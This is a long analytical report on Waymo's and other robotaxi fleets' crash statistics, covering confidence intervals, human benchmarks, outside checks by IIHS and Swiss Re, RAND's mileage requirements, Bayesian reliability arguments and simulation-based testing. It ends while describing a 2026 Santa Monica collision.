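Waymo's most impressive figure, a 95% reduction in serious-injury crashes, is based on only three crashes, one in Phoenix and two in San Francisco. With so few crashes, luck could greatly affect the result. A confidence interval gives the range of true crash rates that are reasonably compatible with the count.

If crashes happen independently and the long-run average for this distance is λ, the Poisson formula gives the chance of exactly *k* crashes:

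P(*k*) = e^(−λ) λ^*k* / *k*!

The upper end of a 95% interval is the value of λ at which a count of three or fewer would have a chance of only 2.5%:

e^(−λ) (1 + λ + λ²/2 + λ³/6) = 0.025

The solution is λ = 8.77. The lower end is 0.62, the value at which the chance of three or more crashes is 2.5%. Three observed crashes are therefore compatible with a true average between 0.62 and 8.77 per 271.3 million miles, or 0.23 to 3.2 per 100 million. The human benchmark is about 21 per 100 million. Compared with the 58 crashes expected at that rate, the range corresponds to a reduction of between 85% and 99%.

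So even allowing for luck, Waymo's cars are clearly involved in fewer serious crashes than the benchmark predicts. But the interval accounts only for luck, not for mistakes in the benchmark or crashes missing from the data.

Some serious crashes may be missing from Waymo's count. Waymo uses the police report to decide whether an injury was serious, and it marks the case "unknown" if it can't get the report in time. The percentages in the December 2025 and June 2026 editions both imply three serious crashes, although the expected number rose from 38 to 58. The cars may have had no serious crashes in those six months, or some police reports may not have arrived yet. As a made-up example, if ten "unknown" cases turned out to be serious, the total would be 13, a 78% reduction from the expected 58.

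The category combines deaths with serious injuries, and the deaths alone are too few for any conclusion.

### How far the result depends on the corrections

A sceptic can remove Waymo's corrections and recalculate. Without the correction for unreported injuries, the human benchmark falls from 3.77 to 2.56, and Waymo's reduction relative to that benchmark falls from 82% to 74%. The next table applies several such changes. Its location adjustment uses the 29% figure from 2024, which may have changed since.

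| Version of the comparison | Waymo rate | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| No correction for unreported injuries | 0.67 | 2.56 | 74% |
| No location adjustment | 0.67 | 2.92 | 77% |
| Neither correction | 0.67 | 1.98 | 66% |
| San Francisco left out | 0.68 | 2.49 | 73% |
| San Francisco left out, no correction for unreported injuries | 0.68 | 1.69 | 60% |

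Removing the corrections is too harsh, because people do leave some injury crashes unreported, while Waymo has to report any alleged injury, even if its severity is unknown. But 32% is a national estimate, and Waymo accepts that under-reporting may vary from place to place. The true reduction could be a few percentage points above or below 82%, and only a large error would bring it below about 70%.

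The airbag figures are the best reason to believe the injury figures. Waymo makes no correction for unreported airbag crashes, and the reduction is still 82%. A robotaxi never has a driver and often has no passengers, so the same collision is less likely to injure anyone than in a human-driven car, which always has at least one person in it. But the airbags in a Waymo car go off whether or not anyone is inside, so if empty seats explained most of the injury reduction, the airbag reduction should be much smaller than 82%.

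The comparison doesn't correct for every difference. Crash rates are higher late at night, but the human mileage data are annual averages, so Waymo can't adjust for the time of day. The age of the human data may also matter. The files that Waymo released in September 2025 have a human benchmark labelled 2022, and American roads have become less deadly since then. If human drivers now had a fifth fewer injury crashes than in the benchmark, Waymo's reduction would be 78%.

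The benchmark also describes the average driver. Waymo would like to compare its cars with sober drivers who are watching the road, but nobody records how many miles such people drive. To match Waymo's cars, those drivers would need to have 82% fewer injury crashes than the average driver, or 74% fewer without the correction for unreported injuries. Some careful drivers may be that good, but it would be hard for the group as a whole to achieve.

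Koopman worried (see section 2) that cheap rides would increase traffic and therefore total harm. By Waymo's figures, injury crashes would rise only if its cars drove more than about 5.6 miles for every human-driven mile they replaced. Waymo puts the threshold at an 80% rise in total miles, but that does not follow from its numbers. The 5.6-mile margin is large, but it doesn't apply to trips people would otherwise make by public transport.

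### Crashes from behind

Waymo's advantage varies a lot between types of crash. It had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, 96% below the benchmark of 404. It had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes against an expected 169, a 48% reduction and the smallest for any type of injury crash Waymo lists. Front-to-rear crashes make up almost half of all its injury crashes.

In every ordinary front-to-rear crash, one car hits and the other is hit. Human drivers should therefore hit another car in about 85 of the 169 expected crashes and be hit in the rest. A robotaxi that never hit another car from behind, but was hit as often as a human driver, would show a 50% reduction, which is very close to Waymo's 48%.

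Two outside sources support this reading. Streetsblog USA (2026) reports that an independent study, discussed below, found that Waymo's cars ran into the back of other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers. In 48 of the 78 crashes Understanding AI covered, another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind. In 24 of those 48, the Waymo car was waiting at a stop sign or traffic light.

If the 91% also holds for injury crashes, Waymo's cars hit another vehicle from behind in about 8 of the 88 crashes and were hit in about 80. At the human rate, they would have been hit 85 times with the correction for unreported injuries, but only about 57 times without it. Other drivers therefore run into the back of Waymo's cars either about as often as into anyone else's or about 40% more often, depending on a correction that nobody can check for this type of crash.

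Cummings claimed that self-driving cars had about twice the usual rate of rear-end collisions. The Waymo data do not support a figure that high for injury crashes, but they do not rule out a smaller increase caused by unexpected braking. Understanding AI found a couple of crashes that may have followed phantom braking. In one, the Waymo car had stopped for an emergency vehicle that may not have existed.

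### Large differences between cities

The human benchmarks for Waymo's five areas are surprisingly far apart.

| Area | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction | Expected human crashes over Waymo's miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% | 180 |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% | 553 |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% | 167 |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% | 68 |
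| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% | 56 |

Waymo's crash rate is only 20% higher in San Francisco than in Phoenix, but the human benchmark is 3.4 times as high there. San Francisco accounts for 30% of the miles and 54% of the expected crashes, so the overall reduction depends heavily on that city's benchmark and falls to 73% when the city is left out.

The gap between the two cities could be real. San Francisco has crowded junctions and many pedestrians, and Waymo's cars may be best at avoiding the crashes that happen on such streets. Part of the gap could come from differences in how police record injuries or from the location adjustment, and the published rates aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

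Los Angeles has the smallest reduction, at 65%, or 49% without the correction for unreported injuries. Even the 49% reduction, with 58 crashes against an expected 114, is too large to be luck. The full range of results, from about half to nine-tenths fewer injury crashes, is probably a better guide to how Waymo would do in a new city than the single figure of 82%. The range doesn't apply to freeways because the comparison covers only surface streets.

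### Whether the record is improving

The optimistic argument relies on improvement, but at first sight Waymo's safety advantage has shrunk slightly.

| Data to | Rider-only miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 7.1 million | 0.41 | 2.80 | 85% |
| December 2025 | 170.7 million | 0.71 | 3.90 | 82% |
| March 2026 | 220.6 million | 0.71 | 3.91 | 82% |
| June 2026 | 271.3 million | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

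The first row comes from *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks at 7.1 million miles*, a paper by Waymo researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues. Its 85% reduction is based on three injury crashes against an expected 20. The same Poisson limits as before, 0.62 and 8.77, give a reduction of between 56% and 97%. The later 82% is well inside that range, so the drop from 85% is not evidence of a decline.

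The rows also measure somewhat different things. The 2023 paper covered three cities, and the latest edition covers five. In October 2024 Waymo began counting crashes with alleged injuries of unknown severity as injury crashes, which added four earlier crashes to its count and makes its record look worse. The location adjustment, which Waymo made in the same month, makes its record look better. Waymo credits two outside readers who wrote to it about its data, Tim Lee and Edouard Hesse, with prompting some of the changes.

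Even with fixed definitions, the benchmark changes as the service grows. In San Francisco it fell from 7.47 in the December edition to 6.71 in the June edition. The benchmark is adjusted to match where Waymo's cars drive, so it probably fell because they now do more of their driving in quieter parts of the Bay Area.

Each edition also includes all the earlier miles, which makes recent changes hard to see. Subtracting the earlier edition from the later one isolates the new miles. In the four cities covered by both the December and June editions, Waymo's cars had 122 injury crashes over the first 170.7 million miles and 54 over the next 92 million. The rate fell from 0.71 to 0.59 per million miles, and the cumulative rate fell in all four cities.

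This is encouraging but not conclusive. If the true rate had not changed, chance would produce a difference of this size about one time in four. Late information could also raise the recent count, as happened in 2024 when a revised report reclassified a crash without injuries as an injury crash.

The reduction in airbag crashes looks just as steady. Gopal (2024), in *Waymo debuts new data hub to showcase its safety*, reported a reduction of 84% over the first 22 million miles, and it is now 82%. Waymo has therefore kept its safety advantage through a large expansion, which is an achievement, since new districts and cities could easily have reduced it. But the data do not yet show the continuing fall in crash rates that one might expect from premise 3 of the optimistic argument.

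### Who has checked the figures

Waymo's methods have been through peer review. The main paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), appeared in the journal Traffic Injury Prevention and covers 56.7 million miles to January 2025. Kusano and other company researchers sorted crashes into 11 types and found none in which Waymo's cars did significantly worse than human drivers. They found a 96% reduction in injury crashes at intersections, with an interval of 87% to 99%, and the hub still shows 96% with almost five times the mileage. Peer reviewers can check whether a method is sensible, but they don't usually recount the crashes.

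Waymo's researchers also follow the RAVE (Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation) checklist, a set of recommendations for studies of this kind. These include comparing human and automated driving on matching outcomes, roads and places, and reporting crashes per mile instead of miles per crash. The choice of unit matters because equal gains in miles per crash can reflect different reductions in the crash rate. Going from 250,000 to 500,000 miles per crash halves the rate, while going from 750,000 to 1 million, also a gain of 250,000 miles, cuts it by only a quarter.

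The reinsurance company Swiss Re worked with Waymo to compare insurance claims, which don't depend on whether anyone called the police. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers. Compared with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, which have better safety equipment than the average car, the reductions were still 86% and 90%, so newer cars explain little of Waymo's advantage. An earlier study found no injury claims, but it covered only 3.8 million miles.

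The studies measured claims by third parties (people outside the insured car). Someone who runs into the back of a Waymo car normally has no claim against it, so these figures reflect fault more closely than the hub's do. This may be why the reduction in injury claims is ten percentage points larger than the reduction in injury crashes. Waymo employees co-wrote the first study, so it was not independent of the company, although its claims data came from a separate source.

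The most useful check came in July 2026 from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body. In *Rise of the machines*, a paper submitted to a journal, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) made their own count of crashes from the reports that companies sent to NHTSA between 2021 and 2024. They first removed duplicates, then cases in which the automation was off or no real crash had happened.

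To account for unreported crashes, IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) lowers the robotaxi count, where Waymo raises the human count. The researchers kept only the crashes they thought a reasonable person would have reported to the police. If someone complained of pain but then left the scene, for example, they judged a report unlikely. Only 22% of 736 crashes met this standard, and 64 of those involved Waymo cars without a driver.

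Collision Repair Mag reports 900,509 crashes for human drivers in about 222 billion miles, or 4.06 per million miles. Waymo had 64 crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million, a reduction of 68% (Poisson interval about 60% to 76%). For injury crashes the reduction was 81%, almost the same as the hub's figure. The two methods handle under-reporting from opposite directions, so their close agreement on injuries is good evidence that the 32% correction is not badly wrong.

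The results vary widely by city. Crash rates were 76% lower than for human drivers in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco, where Waymo claims its largest reduction in injury crashes among cities with long records. Streetsblog USA suggests that inconsistent police reporting may be responsible. Waymo has also pointed out that California's police records miss many crashes without injuries, which would make human drivers there look safer than they are. Those missing crashes can't fully explain the San Francisco result, because Los Angeles is in California too. In Austin the rate was 4% higher than for human drivers, but over only about 555,000 miles. Human drivers would average about two crashes over that distance, so the Austin figure means very little.

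The IIHS study is not fully independent of Waymo either. It uses Waymo's mileage data, because no other company had published any, and Waymo's own crash reports. Teoh and Kidd had earlier co-written the RAVE checklist with Waymo researchers, and Waymo's hub lists IIHS as a research partner. Still, the IIHS team chose its own method and reported results that Waymo would not have highlighted. It also criticised the federal reporting system, which IIHS's president considers inadequate for monitoring a large expansion.

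Understanding AI's review of the 78 crash reports looks at what happened in each crash instead of the crash rate. It found only one crash in which a moving Waymo car hit a person or vehicle and might plausibly have been to blame. The car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica after braking from 17 to 6 miles per hour. Most of the other possible mistakes involved too much caution or stopping in a bad place. In one, a teenager was getting out of a moving car when it ran over his foot and then stayed on it for more than eight minutes. These descriptions come from Waymo, though, and a company's account of its own crash is likely to be favourable.

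Other critics accept the numbers but question how widely they apply. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) note that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. This criticism is fair, because the record covers only Waymo's cars on surface streets in five areas, and extending the claim to other places needs further evidence.

### Tesla and the other companies

Tesla's crash figures can't be compared directly with Waymo's. Most driving with Tesla's software takes place in customers' cars with a human supervising, so those cars' crash rate doesn't measure the software alone.

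Tesla's robotaxis would be a fairer comparison. Understanding AI found that Tesla reported two injury crashes in July 2025 and none from August to mid-March 2026. But only about 20 Tesla cars were running without supervision in June 2026, so most of the earlier reports must concern cars with a safety monitor on board. Tesla also redacts almost all the important information in its crash reports, including the description of what happened, so outsiders can't apply the IIHS test or tell whether the car hit someone or was hit.

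Tesla has since begun to publish driverless mileage, but the distances are short. If Dallas resembles Waymo's cities, human drivers would have about 2.3 injury crashes over the 608,130 miles Tesla has covered there, and cars as safe as Waymo's would have about 0.4. The chance of having no injury crashes over that distance would be 10% for average human drivers and 67% for cars as safe as Waymo's. A record with no injury crashes would therefore be mildly favorable evidence for Tesla, but it could not show that Tesla's cars match Waymo's.

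The same problem is worse for the smaller American companies. Between August 2025 and mid-March 2026, Zoox reported five injury crashes and May Mobility two, some with a safety driver in the car. Nobody can calculate crash rates from those counts without the matching mileage. Baidu's Apollo Go announced in February 2026 that it had passed 118 million driverless miles, but the Chinese government publishes no crash data. Steven Shladover, a professor at Berkeley, told Understanding AI that censors also remove the public's posts about driverless car crashes.

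## How many miles a claim about deaths needs

Waymo has driven far enough to show that its cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the same streets. Deaths are much rarer. Americans drive about 90 million miles for each road death, so at that rate about three people would have died over the 271.3 million miles Waymo reports. With so few expected deaths, chance can hide a large difference between Waymo's death rate and the national one, whether Waymo's is higher or lower.

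### The bound after a record with no deaths

Suppose a fleet's true death rate is *r* per mile and deaths occur independently. The chance of no deaths in *n* miles is then e^(−*rn*). A dangerous fleet can have a clean record over a short distance, so a tester asks how high *r* could be before a clean record became implausible. The usual cut-off is a chance of 5%:

e^(−*rn*) = 0.05, which gives *r* = −ln(0.05)/*n*, or about 3/*n*

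After *n* miles without a death, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the death rate is below 3/*n* per mile. Showing that the rate is below the human one of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles therefore takes 275 million miles without a death, the best-known figure in Kalra and Paddock's RAND study. They note that the car industry sometimes accepts 50% confidence for vehicle components. At that level, 64 million miles would be enough.

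"95% confidence" means that a fleet at least as deadly as human drivers would have had at most a 5% chance of recording no deaths. This differs from a 95% probability that the fleet is safer than human drivers, which also depends on how likely the fleet was to be safer before it drove any miles.

A death raises the requirement. After *k* deaths, the tester uses the Poisson formula from section 5 to find the average μ at which *k* or fewer deaths would have a 5% chance, and divides μ by the human rate. (Only the upper limit matters here, so it gets the full 5% and not 2.5%.)

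| Deaths so far | μ | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.09 per 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 275 million |
| 1 | 4.74 | 435 million |
| 2 | 6.30 | 578 million |
| 3 | 7.75 | 711 million |

A company shouldn't be allowed to retest at each mileage in this table until it passes. A fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers has a 5% chance of passing at 275 million miles. If it can try again at 435, 578 and 711 million, its chance of passing at least once rises to about 11%. The regulator therefore has to set the test distance in advance or require more miles at each attempt.

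### RAND's three questions

Kalra and Paddock asked how far a fleet must drive without a failure to show that it is no worse than human drivers. They also asked how far it must drive to measure its failure rate to within 20%, and to show that it is better than human drivers if its true failure rate is 20% lower than theirs. They answered each question for deaths, reported injuries and reported crashes.

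| What the fleet must show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Injuries (77) | Crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, after a clean record | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Its own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Better than human drivers, if truly 20% better | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Measuring a death rate precisely requires many deaths. The margin of error on a count of *x* deaths is about 1.96/√*x* of the count, so a margin of 20% requires (1.96/0.2)² = 96 deaths. At the human rate, 96 deaths would occur over 8.8 billion miles.

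For the 20% improvement, the fleet's rate would be 0.872 deaths per 100 million miles, and the distance is

*n* = 0.872×10⁻⁸ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (1.09×10⁻⁸ − 0.872×10⁻⁸))² = 11.3 billion miles

The 1.645 sets the confidence level at 95%, and the 0.842 sets the power, the chance of detecting a real improvement, at 80%. Leaving out the 0.842 gives 5 billion miles, which also appears in the report, but a fleet that was truly 20% safer would fail a test of that length half the time. Even over 11.3 billion miles, the difference to detect is only about 99 deaths compared with 124.

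The number of miles needed depends heavily on how much safer the fleet is than human drivers. Showing a 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles. But a fleet that cut deaths by 82%, the reduction Waymo reports for injury crashes, would have about a 79% chance of reaching 435 million miles with no more than one death, which is enough to pass. RAND's billions of miles are therefore a much smaller obstacle for a fleet that is far safer than human drivers than for one that is only slightly safer.

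RAND calculated that 100 test cars would need 400 years to drive the 8.8 billion miles. In December 2025 Derek Jones, a software researcher, called that calculation silly on the mailing list where Koopman had also posted. He argued that a fleet of 100,000 cars, each driven for an hour a day on 250 days a year, would finish in 14 years. Lorenzo Strigini, a reliability researcher at City St George's in London, replied that RAND had asked whether a company could prove its cars safe before they were widely used. He wrote that regulators can tell from past records that most large airliners are safe, but when they certify a new type, they have to judge whether it will be an exception.

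Jones is right that a large fleet can drive the necessary miles sooner, but as Strigini points out, passengers and pedestrians who share the road with 100,000 cars are exposed to the risk while the evidence accumulates.

### The deaths in Waymo's record so far

Waymo's cars drove about 51 million miles between April and June 2026. At that pace they passed RAND's 275 million miles in early July, but not without a fatal crash.

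At least two people have died in crashes involving Waymo's cars. Understanding AI describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist hit the rear of a Waymo car as it turned into a car park. A second car was passing where the rider landed, and the rider died in hospital. The other death is less well documented. Humanoid Liability, an unofficial website that tracks incidents, lists it as the result of a San Francisco collision in January 2025.

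The total is at least two, but probably not much higher. Waymo's category for serious injuries and deaths included three crashes up to the end of June 2026, so at most three were fatal, unless police reports were still missing. Waymo does not report deaths separately, and says it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on them.

If both deaths count, regardless of fault, the best estimate is 0.74 deaths per 100 million miles. The 95% upper limit is 2.3, more than twice the human rate, and a third death would raise it to 2.9. A fleet as deadly as the average human driver would have two or fewer deaths over this distance about 43% of the time. A fleet that was 82% safer would have two or more about 10% of the time. The record therefore fits a fleet no safer than human drivers, and it also fits a much safer one, though less well.

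The motorcyclist's death would probably not count against Waymo if only at-fault deaths were counted. If neither death counts, the upper limit falls to 1.10 per 100 million miles, exactly the American rate for 2025. But the two rates are not comparable, because the human rate includes deaths in crashes that the driver did not cause. If half of the deaths in the human rate were somebody else's fault (an invented share), the comparable human rate would be about 0.55, and the fleet would need roughly 550 million miles without an at-fault death to bring its upper limit down to that rate.

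The comparison that ignores fault is also mismatched, but to Waymo's disadvantage. The national rate of 1.10 counts deaths, but as with injury crashes, a fair benchmark would count the vehicles involved, and that rate would be higher.

But the national rate also covers many roads unlike the city streets where Waymo mostly drives, and it includes motorcycles, which have about 23 deaths per 100 million miles according to Kalra and Paddock. Leaving out motorcycles would lower the benchmark, so the test would require more miles. Waymo has published a benchmark for fatal crashes in the areas where it operates and plans to use that benchmark once it has driven enough miles.

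### What the calculation assumes

All these figures assume that one unchanged system drives under stable conditions and that each death is independent of the others, but none of this is true of a real fleet.

Waymo pools the miles from all its software releases, explaining that splitting them would leave too few miles in each group for a statistical result and that grouping releases is common in vehicle safety research. Pooling is reasonable for estimating how much harm the service has done so far, but it is much less informative about the version now on the road. The release that drove past school buses was in wide use for about eight weeks, or 16 million miles at the fleet's pace then. If that release's miles had been the only evidence, a record of no deaths would have shown only that its death rate was below about 19 per 100 million miles, which is 17 times the human rate.

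The independence assumption fails when one fault affects many cars. In early April 2026, Baidu's robotaxis suddenly stopped across Wuhan, some of them on freeways, and Understanding AI reports that this seems to have caused several crashes. A fleet whose deaths come mainly from such rare events can drive for years without a death and then have several in an afternoon. The 3/*n* bound would be too optimistic for that fleet, because a hundred million miles between events may amount to one lucky stretch.

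Strigini accepts Koopman's point that the assumptions are normally wrong, but still finds the calculation useful because it shows what a company could claim if every mile were fully relevant. A claim that fails even under those conditions is certainly too strong.

### Why testing cannot show very high reliability

Aircraft engineers faced these limits long before robotaxis existed. To show by testing alone that a failure occurs less than once in a billion flight hours, they would need about 3 billion flight hours without that failure. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would take more than 340 years to fly that many hours.

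In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) examined whether anything could shorten the testing required. One possibility was to use the trend in failures. If engineers fix each fault as it appears, the time between failures grows, and they can use a statistical model to project that growth. In the paper's example, a military-style command and control system, the average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold between the 40th and 130th failures, while total testing time rose nearly twelvefold.

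They explain this by the order in which faults turn up. Engineers find and remove the faults that cause frequent failures early. The remaining faults are so rare that each takes longer to find, and removing it improves the system less. Software written by hand therefore has a long tail too. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

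A repair can also introduce a new fault, and nothing limits how bad the new one might be. They argue that the only way to be confident in the repair is to run the software for a long time without a failure. Premise 3 of the optimistic argument, that the software is improving, therefore can't replace the miles of driving. A falling failure rate is a good sign, but projecting it forward assumes that the next change will be like the earlier ones.

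Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA shared these concerns in their 1993 paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Some engineers took such arguments as a reason to stop asking for reliability figures and to certify software by the quality of its development process. Littlewood and Strigini disagree in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), because good practice doesn't guarantee an ultra-reliable product and there is little hard evidence of how much it helps. If nobody can demonstrate the required reliability, they think society should choose openly between accepting a lower requirement, accepting limited confidence and not using the system.

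They also say they never set a universal limit on what testing can show. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing is affordable. By 2011, cheap computing had already raised it by letting engineers simulate far more operation than before, though they then had to trust the simulator.

Once in service, a large fleet can drive enough miles to show that it matches the human death rate. But showing by mileage alone that it is a hundred times safer than human drivers would take 27.5 billion miles without a death, or about 135 years at Waymo's pace in spring 2026.

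### Adding miles to earlier confidence

Before a company starts test driving, it already has some reason to think its car is safe, because it has designed the car with precautions, inspected it and run it in simulation. Bayesian inference combines this earlier confidence with the driving record. It normally needs a full prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible death rate, but nobody can supply one without making parts of it up. When the record contains few or no deaths, those made-up parts can decide the result.

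Zhao, Salako, Strigini and colleagues (2020) avoid this in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* by using conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only what they can justify, such as 90% confidence that the car meets its design goal. The calculation then uses whichever prior distribution consistent with that statement gives the least favourable answer.

Let ε be the death rate the designers aim for, θ the prior confidence that they have achieved it, and *p* the rate they need to show. After *n* miles without a death, the confidence that the true rate is no higher than *p* is at least

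θe^(−ε*n*) / (θe^(−ε*n*) + (1 − θ)e^(−*pn*))

Suppose 100 car designs have passed the same checks, and 90 of them meet a goal of being 100 times safer than human drivers. The method assumes that the other ten are only just worse than human drivers, because much deadlier designs would be easier to detect. After 69 million miles each, about 89 of the 90 good designs and about 4.7 of the ten bad ones have had no deaths, so 95% of the designs with no deaths are good.

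So 69 million miles are enough here, a quarter of RAND's figure. But the reduction comes entirely from the assessor's 90% confidence before the test. The table uses the formulas of Zhao and colleagues, with a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and the same goal.

| Confidence before driving | Miles needed with no deaths | Miles needed after one death |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 69 million | 1.6 billion |
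| 50% | 273 million | 1.8 billion |
| 10% | 476 million | 2.0 billion |

The large jump in the miles needed after a single death depends partly on the floor that Zhao and colleagues set, which is the lowest death rate that is physically possible, given events such as a tyre failing on a highway. Their floor is one death in 10¹⁵ miles. In the least favourable case, a car that met its goal would be that safe, so a death would be extremely unlikely and therefore strong evidence that the car missed the goal. If the floor were one death in 100 billion miles, the distance needed for 90% confidence would fall from 1.6 billion miles to about 710 million.

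The floor also has to match which deaths are counted. A motorcyclist can run into the back of even a perfect car, so a floor of one in 10¹⁵ is too low when deaths are counted regardless of fault. Applying these formulas unchanged to Waymo's two deaths would give a far too harsh result.

Caution in one part of a calculation doesn't guarantee a cautious result. Zhao and colleagues show that the least favourable prior for one question can give an over-optimistic answer to another. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, found that assessors who try to use coarse data conservatively can still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. They consider a safety monitor that either lets the car proceed or intervenes. In their made-up log of 50,000 decisions, it intervenes needlessly twice and misses a danger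 twice. A coarser log would record four errors without distinguishing the two kinds.

The prior confidence is the hardest number to justify. Zhao and colleagues would start with similar systems that passed the same checks and calculate what fraction later proved free of safety faults. They would then lower that number somewhat in case the history is misleading, and raise it if the car does well in simulation. Their most promising source of confidence is a simple safety subsystem, such as one that only brings the car to a safe stop, because engineers can verify it by conventional methods if it contains no learned parts.

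Both sources are weak for current robotaxis. Waymo says the layer that checks its cars' paths is itself AI-based, so engineers can't verify it as they would a simple stopping mechanism. Few driverless fleets exist, so there is little history for estimating a fraction. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that even for conventional software, nobody was recording how often a property that engineers had "proved" turned out to be false. An assessor who claims 90% confidence on this basis is mostly reporting an opinion, and if 50% is just as defensible, the requirement goes back up to 273 million miles.

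## Testing situations that roads rarely supply

Even hundreds of millions of miles of driving provide little evidence of how a car handles very rare events. Waymo's fleet has probably encountered an event that occurs once in 100 million miles only two or three times. If the software fails at that event one time in five, there is about a 58% chance that it has not failed yet. By the 3/*n* rule from section 6, showing that the failure rate for this event is below 1% takes 300 encounters without a failure, or about 30 billion miles of ordinary driving. On a track or in a simulator, engineers can stage those 300 encounters without endangering the public.

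### Track trials and replayed drives

On a closed track, staff can make another car cut in, or push a dummy into the road, and repeat the scene as often as they like. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes how Waymo records the car's sensor data during these staged conflicts and turns the recordings into simulations, which staff can rerun on each new version of the software. They base the scenes on human crashes and near-crashes, Waymo's own test driving, and what engineers know about the car and its operational design domain. In every scene, another road user does something surprising. Waymo wants results within several weeks of finishing a new version, so it relies mostly on simulation.

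To pass, the software must do at least as well as a modelled human driver in each group of similar scenes, though it may do worse in individual scenes. Waymo doesn't weight the scenes by how often they occur on the road, so a pass is evidence that the car can handle these conflicts but doesn't provide a crash rate.

Ordinary test drives also provide test cases. When a safety driver takes over, nobody knows whether the software would have crashed. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes how Waymo uses simulation to find out. Engineers start the simulation with the car's position and speed just before the takeover, let the software drive on, and check whether the simulated car overlaps with another road user's recorded position. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, reports 47 contacts in 6.1 million miles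 for 2019, 18 on the road and 29 only in simulation.

Recorded road users can't react to the simulated car, so analysts have to judge what those people would have done, for instance whether the driver behind would have braked in time. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) accepts that simulation alone isn't credible enough to show that a car is ready, and that real driving alone can't cover enough situations.

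### Substituting the software in fatal crashes

Developers of a new fleet have very few of its own fatal crashes to learn from, but they can use the many recorded in police files. *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021) started with all 107 fatal crashes from 2008 to 2017 in Chandler, Arizona, where Waymo already ran driverless taxis. An outside engineering firm, which didn't know what the work was for, reconstructed the vehicles' movements from police reports, photographs and other records. Waymo then simulated the crashes with its software in place of one driver at a time.

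The software replaced only drivers of cars and other light vehicles, on roads that Waymo could map and that had speed limits of 45 mph or less. These restrictions left 72 crashes, which produced 91 simulations because the software could replace either driver in some of them.

| Driver replaced | Simulations | Crash avoided | Crash less severe | Outcome unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the one whose surprising move began the conflict | 52 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
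| the one who had to respond | 39 | 32 | 4 | 3 |

In the three unchanged cases, another vehicle ran into the back of the car.

The perfect score in the top row is less impressive because software that obeys signals and can't be impaired by alcohol avoids most of the mistakes involved almost by definition. Drivers start conflicts by running red lights or failing to give way, and the police recorded many drivers in these crashes as impaired. The bottom row is a better test, because someone else created the danger. But Waymo ran each case once, using a single estimate of how the vehicles had moved, so the results don't allow for errors in the reconstructions.

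The study's main limitation is that it used only crashes that human drivers had. Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge that a driverless fleet might have different ones. For example, the files from Chandler could not have shown that a driverless car would pass a stopped school bus to get out of the bus's way.

### A model of an always attentive driver

Many of the drivers in the Chandler crashes were drunk or barely reacted, so outperforming them doesn't prove much. Waymo therefore built a model called NIEON, for "non-impaired, eyes on the conflict". It represents a sober driver who is always watching the danger, though Waymo admits that everyone looks away sometimes. The model uses data from human drivers to estimate a response time from how quickly the evidence of danger builds up. It then tries braking alone and braking while swerving left or right, and Waymo uses the best result.

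Scanlon and colleagues ran the NIEON model on the Chandler crashes. Excluding the three rear-end collisions, Waymo's software had to respond to someone else in 36 cases. It avoided 20 of these crashes through ordinary careful driving, with no emergency manoeuvre. In the other 16 cases, the software prevented 12 crashes and the model prevented 10. The software reduced the risk of serious injury by 93%, compared with 84% for the model.

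A lead of two crashes is small, and Waymo wrote both the software and the benchmark. The result also depends heavily on the assumed response time. In three of the six crashes the model failed to prevent, it had not begun to brake or swerve before impact.

The comparison also covers only part of driving. The model takes over after a conflict has begun and starts with the speed and position of Waymo's car, so it can't test whether an attentive human would have approached more slowly. This matters because ordinary careful driving had prevented more of the crashes than emergency manoeuvres did. In one case the model did slightly worse than the human in the original crash. The human had been driving just below the speed limit, while the model started at Waymo's speed, which was exactly the limit.

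### The collision in Santa Monica

Approach speed is the main question about the Waymo car that hit a child in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026. According to the preliminary account in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), at about 8:30 a.m. the car dropped off a passenger in front of an elementary school, turned the corner and continued at 17 mph with no one inside. A nine-year-old girl got out of a car in a queue of oncoming traffic and crossed quickly behind a large SUV, in front of the Waymo car. It braked but hit her, causing minor injuries. She did not go to hospital by ambulance.

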